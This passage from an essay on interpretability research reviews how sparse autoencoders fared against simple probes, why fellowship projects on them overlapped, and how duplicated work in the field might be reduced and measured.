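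*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared SAE features with ordinary probes. SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. They also seemed good at exposing spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. Nanda, one of the people who had done most to popularise SAEs, was a co-author.

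DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion after its own tests showed that probes were much better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent, and it announced that it was stopping work on SAEs. By December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a wider move from reverse-engineering models to directly solving problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI. Sharkey's group had also given up on SAEs, for theoretical reasons, and was trying to decompose models' parameters instead of their activity.

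### Where the method stands now

Research on SAEs has continued, and Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies in October 2026. In one benchmark they discuss, researchers tried to control which language a Llama model wrote in. Steering with a direction taken directly from the model's activations scored 84.5, against 42.3 for a direction built from SAE features. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a probe or a steering vector when the target is known, and using SAEs mainly to discover things nobody has thought to look for.

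That is a much smaller role than many people expected in 2024. agarriga thinks abandoning SAEs is an overcorrection, since many features are interpretable, but also reports that SAEs explain only about 80% of the variation in a model's activity. New versions still appear. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) proposes a repair for TopK, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) turns to sparse coding, an older family of methods. Researchers also continue to examine how SAEs are evaluated. Korznikov and colleagues compare SAEs with random baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the benchmarks.

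The survey's citations give a rough estimate of how much of this work was repetition. Its main text cites about 20 papers that mainly propose a new design or training method and about 15 that mainly test existing ones. Most of the others apply SAEs to a particular task. Seven of the 20 change the rule for which features are active, and at least three of those seven (TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) came into wide use. Depending on whether those three count as repetition, between four and seven of the 35 papers (11 to 20%) were close variations on one idea, while about 40% were tests of existing designs or methods. A critical survey probably cites more tests and fewer minor variants than the literature contains, so the share of variations is probably higher among workshop papers and forum posts.

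Few of these variants seem to have repeated earlier work unknowingly, since most were openly presented as improvements on it. The field lost more by improving SAEs before comparing them with probes, an older method, even though the comparison required few resources. Nanda wrote in 2024 that SAEs ought to beat existing methods in a fair comparison on at least some practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues published their comparison in February 2025, some 16 months after Anthropic's paper, and by then many people had spent a fellowship improving SAEs, whose advantage over simpler tools nobody had established.

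### Why projects overlap

Newcomers to interpretability learn from the same few sources. In the SAE section of his reading list, Nanda recommends eight main papers, including three by his MATS fellows and one by his team at DeepMind. He warns readers that he is biased towards his own work. He also points them to ARENA's tutorial on SAEs. agarriga attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers he was mentoring.

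Shared reading makes unknowing repetition less likely, because everyone has heard of the main results, but it encourages small variations, because everyone has those same results in mind when looking for a project. People who take several fellowships, about a fifth of the alumni in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, probably have a similar effect, because they bring both their topics and their knowledge of what has failed to the next programme.

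Narrowing the choice of questions makes duplicated work more likely. If 300 fellows each picked one of 10,000 questions at random, about 4 or 5 pairs would share a question. With 1,000 questions, about 45 pairs would.

Short deadlines and ready-made tools especially favour variations on existing methods. A fellow with ten weeks can take existing SAE software, change the activation rule, and finish with a graph showing lower reconstruction error. If she asks whether SAEs are useful at all, she has to build strong alternatives to compare them with, and she may get a negative result that is hard to publish.

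Many negative results stay private. agarriga mentions in passing that sparse autoencoders were no help at all in their own research with small recurrent networks. A remark like that could save another researcher a month, but only if they happen to read it. Nobody knows how many fellows reached the same conclusion and moved on to another project without publishing it.

Company secrecy causes the same problem on a larger scale, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has tried an idea on its own models and dropped it. DeepMind's decision to publish its disappointing SAE results shows how openness helps. If the team had switched to probes without saying so, applicants would probably have kept proposing SAE projects to its members, and other mentors would have kept approving them.

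### Project lists and published failures

Public project lists are the simplest remedy already in use. SPAR names the mentors and describes each project before the work begins, so the four groups studying hidden reasoning could agree to share test sets or divide up the models. A list of plans doesn't record the results, but AI Safety Camp also published *ai safety camp 10 outputs*, a list of what its 2025 teams produced, including unfinished work. One participant used artificial data to find out when SAEs learn the true features, and another team reported preliminary findings it had yet to validate.

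Reviews of open problems can steer people away from crowded questions. In a January 2025 review that Apollo Research compiled for the funder Schmidt Sciences, Sharkey and colleagues warned that current ways of decomposing networks lacked solid theoretical foundations. Fellows who took that warning seriously had a reason to work on the foundations rather than the activation rule. But a popular review can also make the topics it lists crowded if hundreds of applicants choose from them.

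Some researchers do publish failures. Nanda's reading list includes a DeepMind project that tried to explain how models store facts and, in his words, "failed". The team still wrote up the attempt and ruled out some of the simpler explanations. Programmes could make this routine by asking every fellow who abandons a project to write a page on what they tried and why they stopped. Each fellow could do this in an afternoon, and the next cohort could search these pages before choosing projects.

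Teams can also coordinate before they start, as Lindsey and colleagues did for their joint work on transcoders. One shared comparison is more useful than several papers that each test a new version under different conditions.

### How to measure duplication

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of duplicated work in alignment research. Garg's labels and the conference tracker measure how crowded a theme is, but two papers can share a theme without duplicating each other's work.

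Comparing abstracts would come closer. A language model can convert each abstract into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For two abstracts with vectors *u* and *v*,

similarity = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (‖*u*‖ × ‖*v*‖)

The cosine similarity of two texts' vectors is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. The tracker's 657 interpretability papers form about 215,000 pairs, few enough for a laptop to compare in seconds. An analyst would keep the most similar pairs and sort them by date and citation.

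| Time between the papers | Does the later one cite the earlier? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about three months | No | Simultaneous discovery |
| Longer | No | Unknowing repetition |
| Any | Yes | Replication or variation |

Someone would still have to read a sample of the pairs, because two papers on SAEs share much of their vocabulary even when their questions differ, and two teams can describe the same effect in different words. Known cases, such as the two SAE papers of 2023, would help to set the threshold. The analyst would also need to run the same test on another subfield of similar size, because some overlap is normal everywhere.

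The 801 submissions to the 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, whose abstracts the organisers already have, would be better for studying duplicated work than conference papers. Reviewers tend to reject work that looks unoriginal, which hides some of the repetition, but the submissions include the rejected papers. They were also written for the same deadline, so few authors could have read one another's results.
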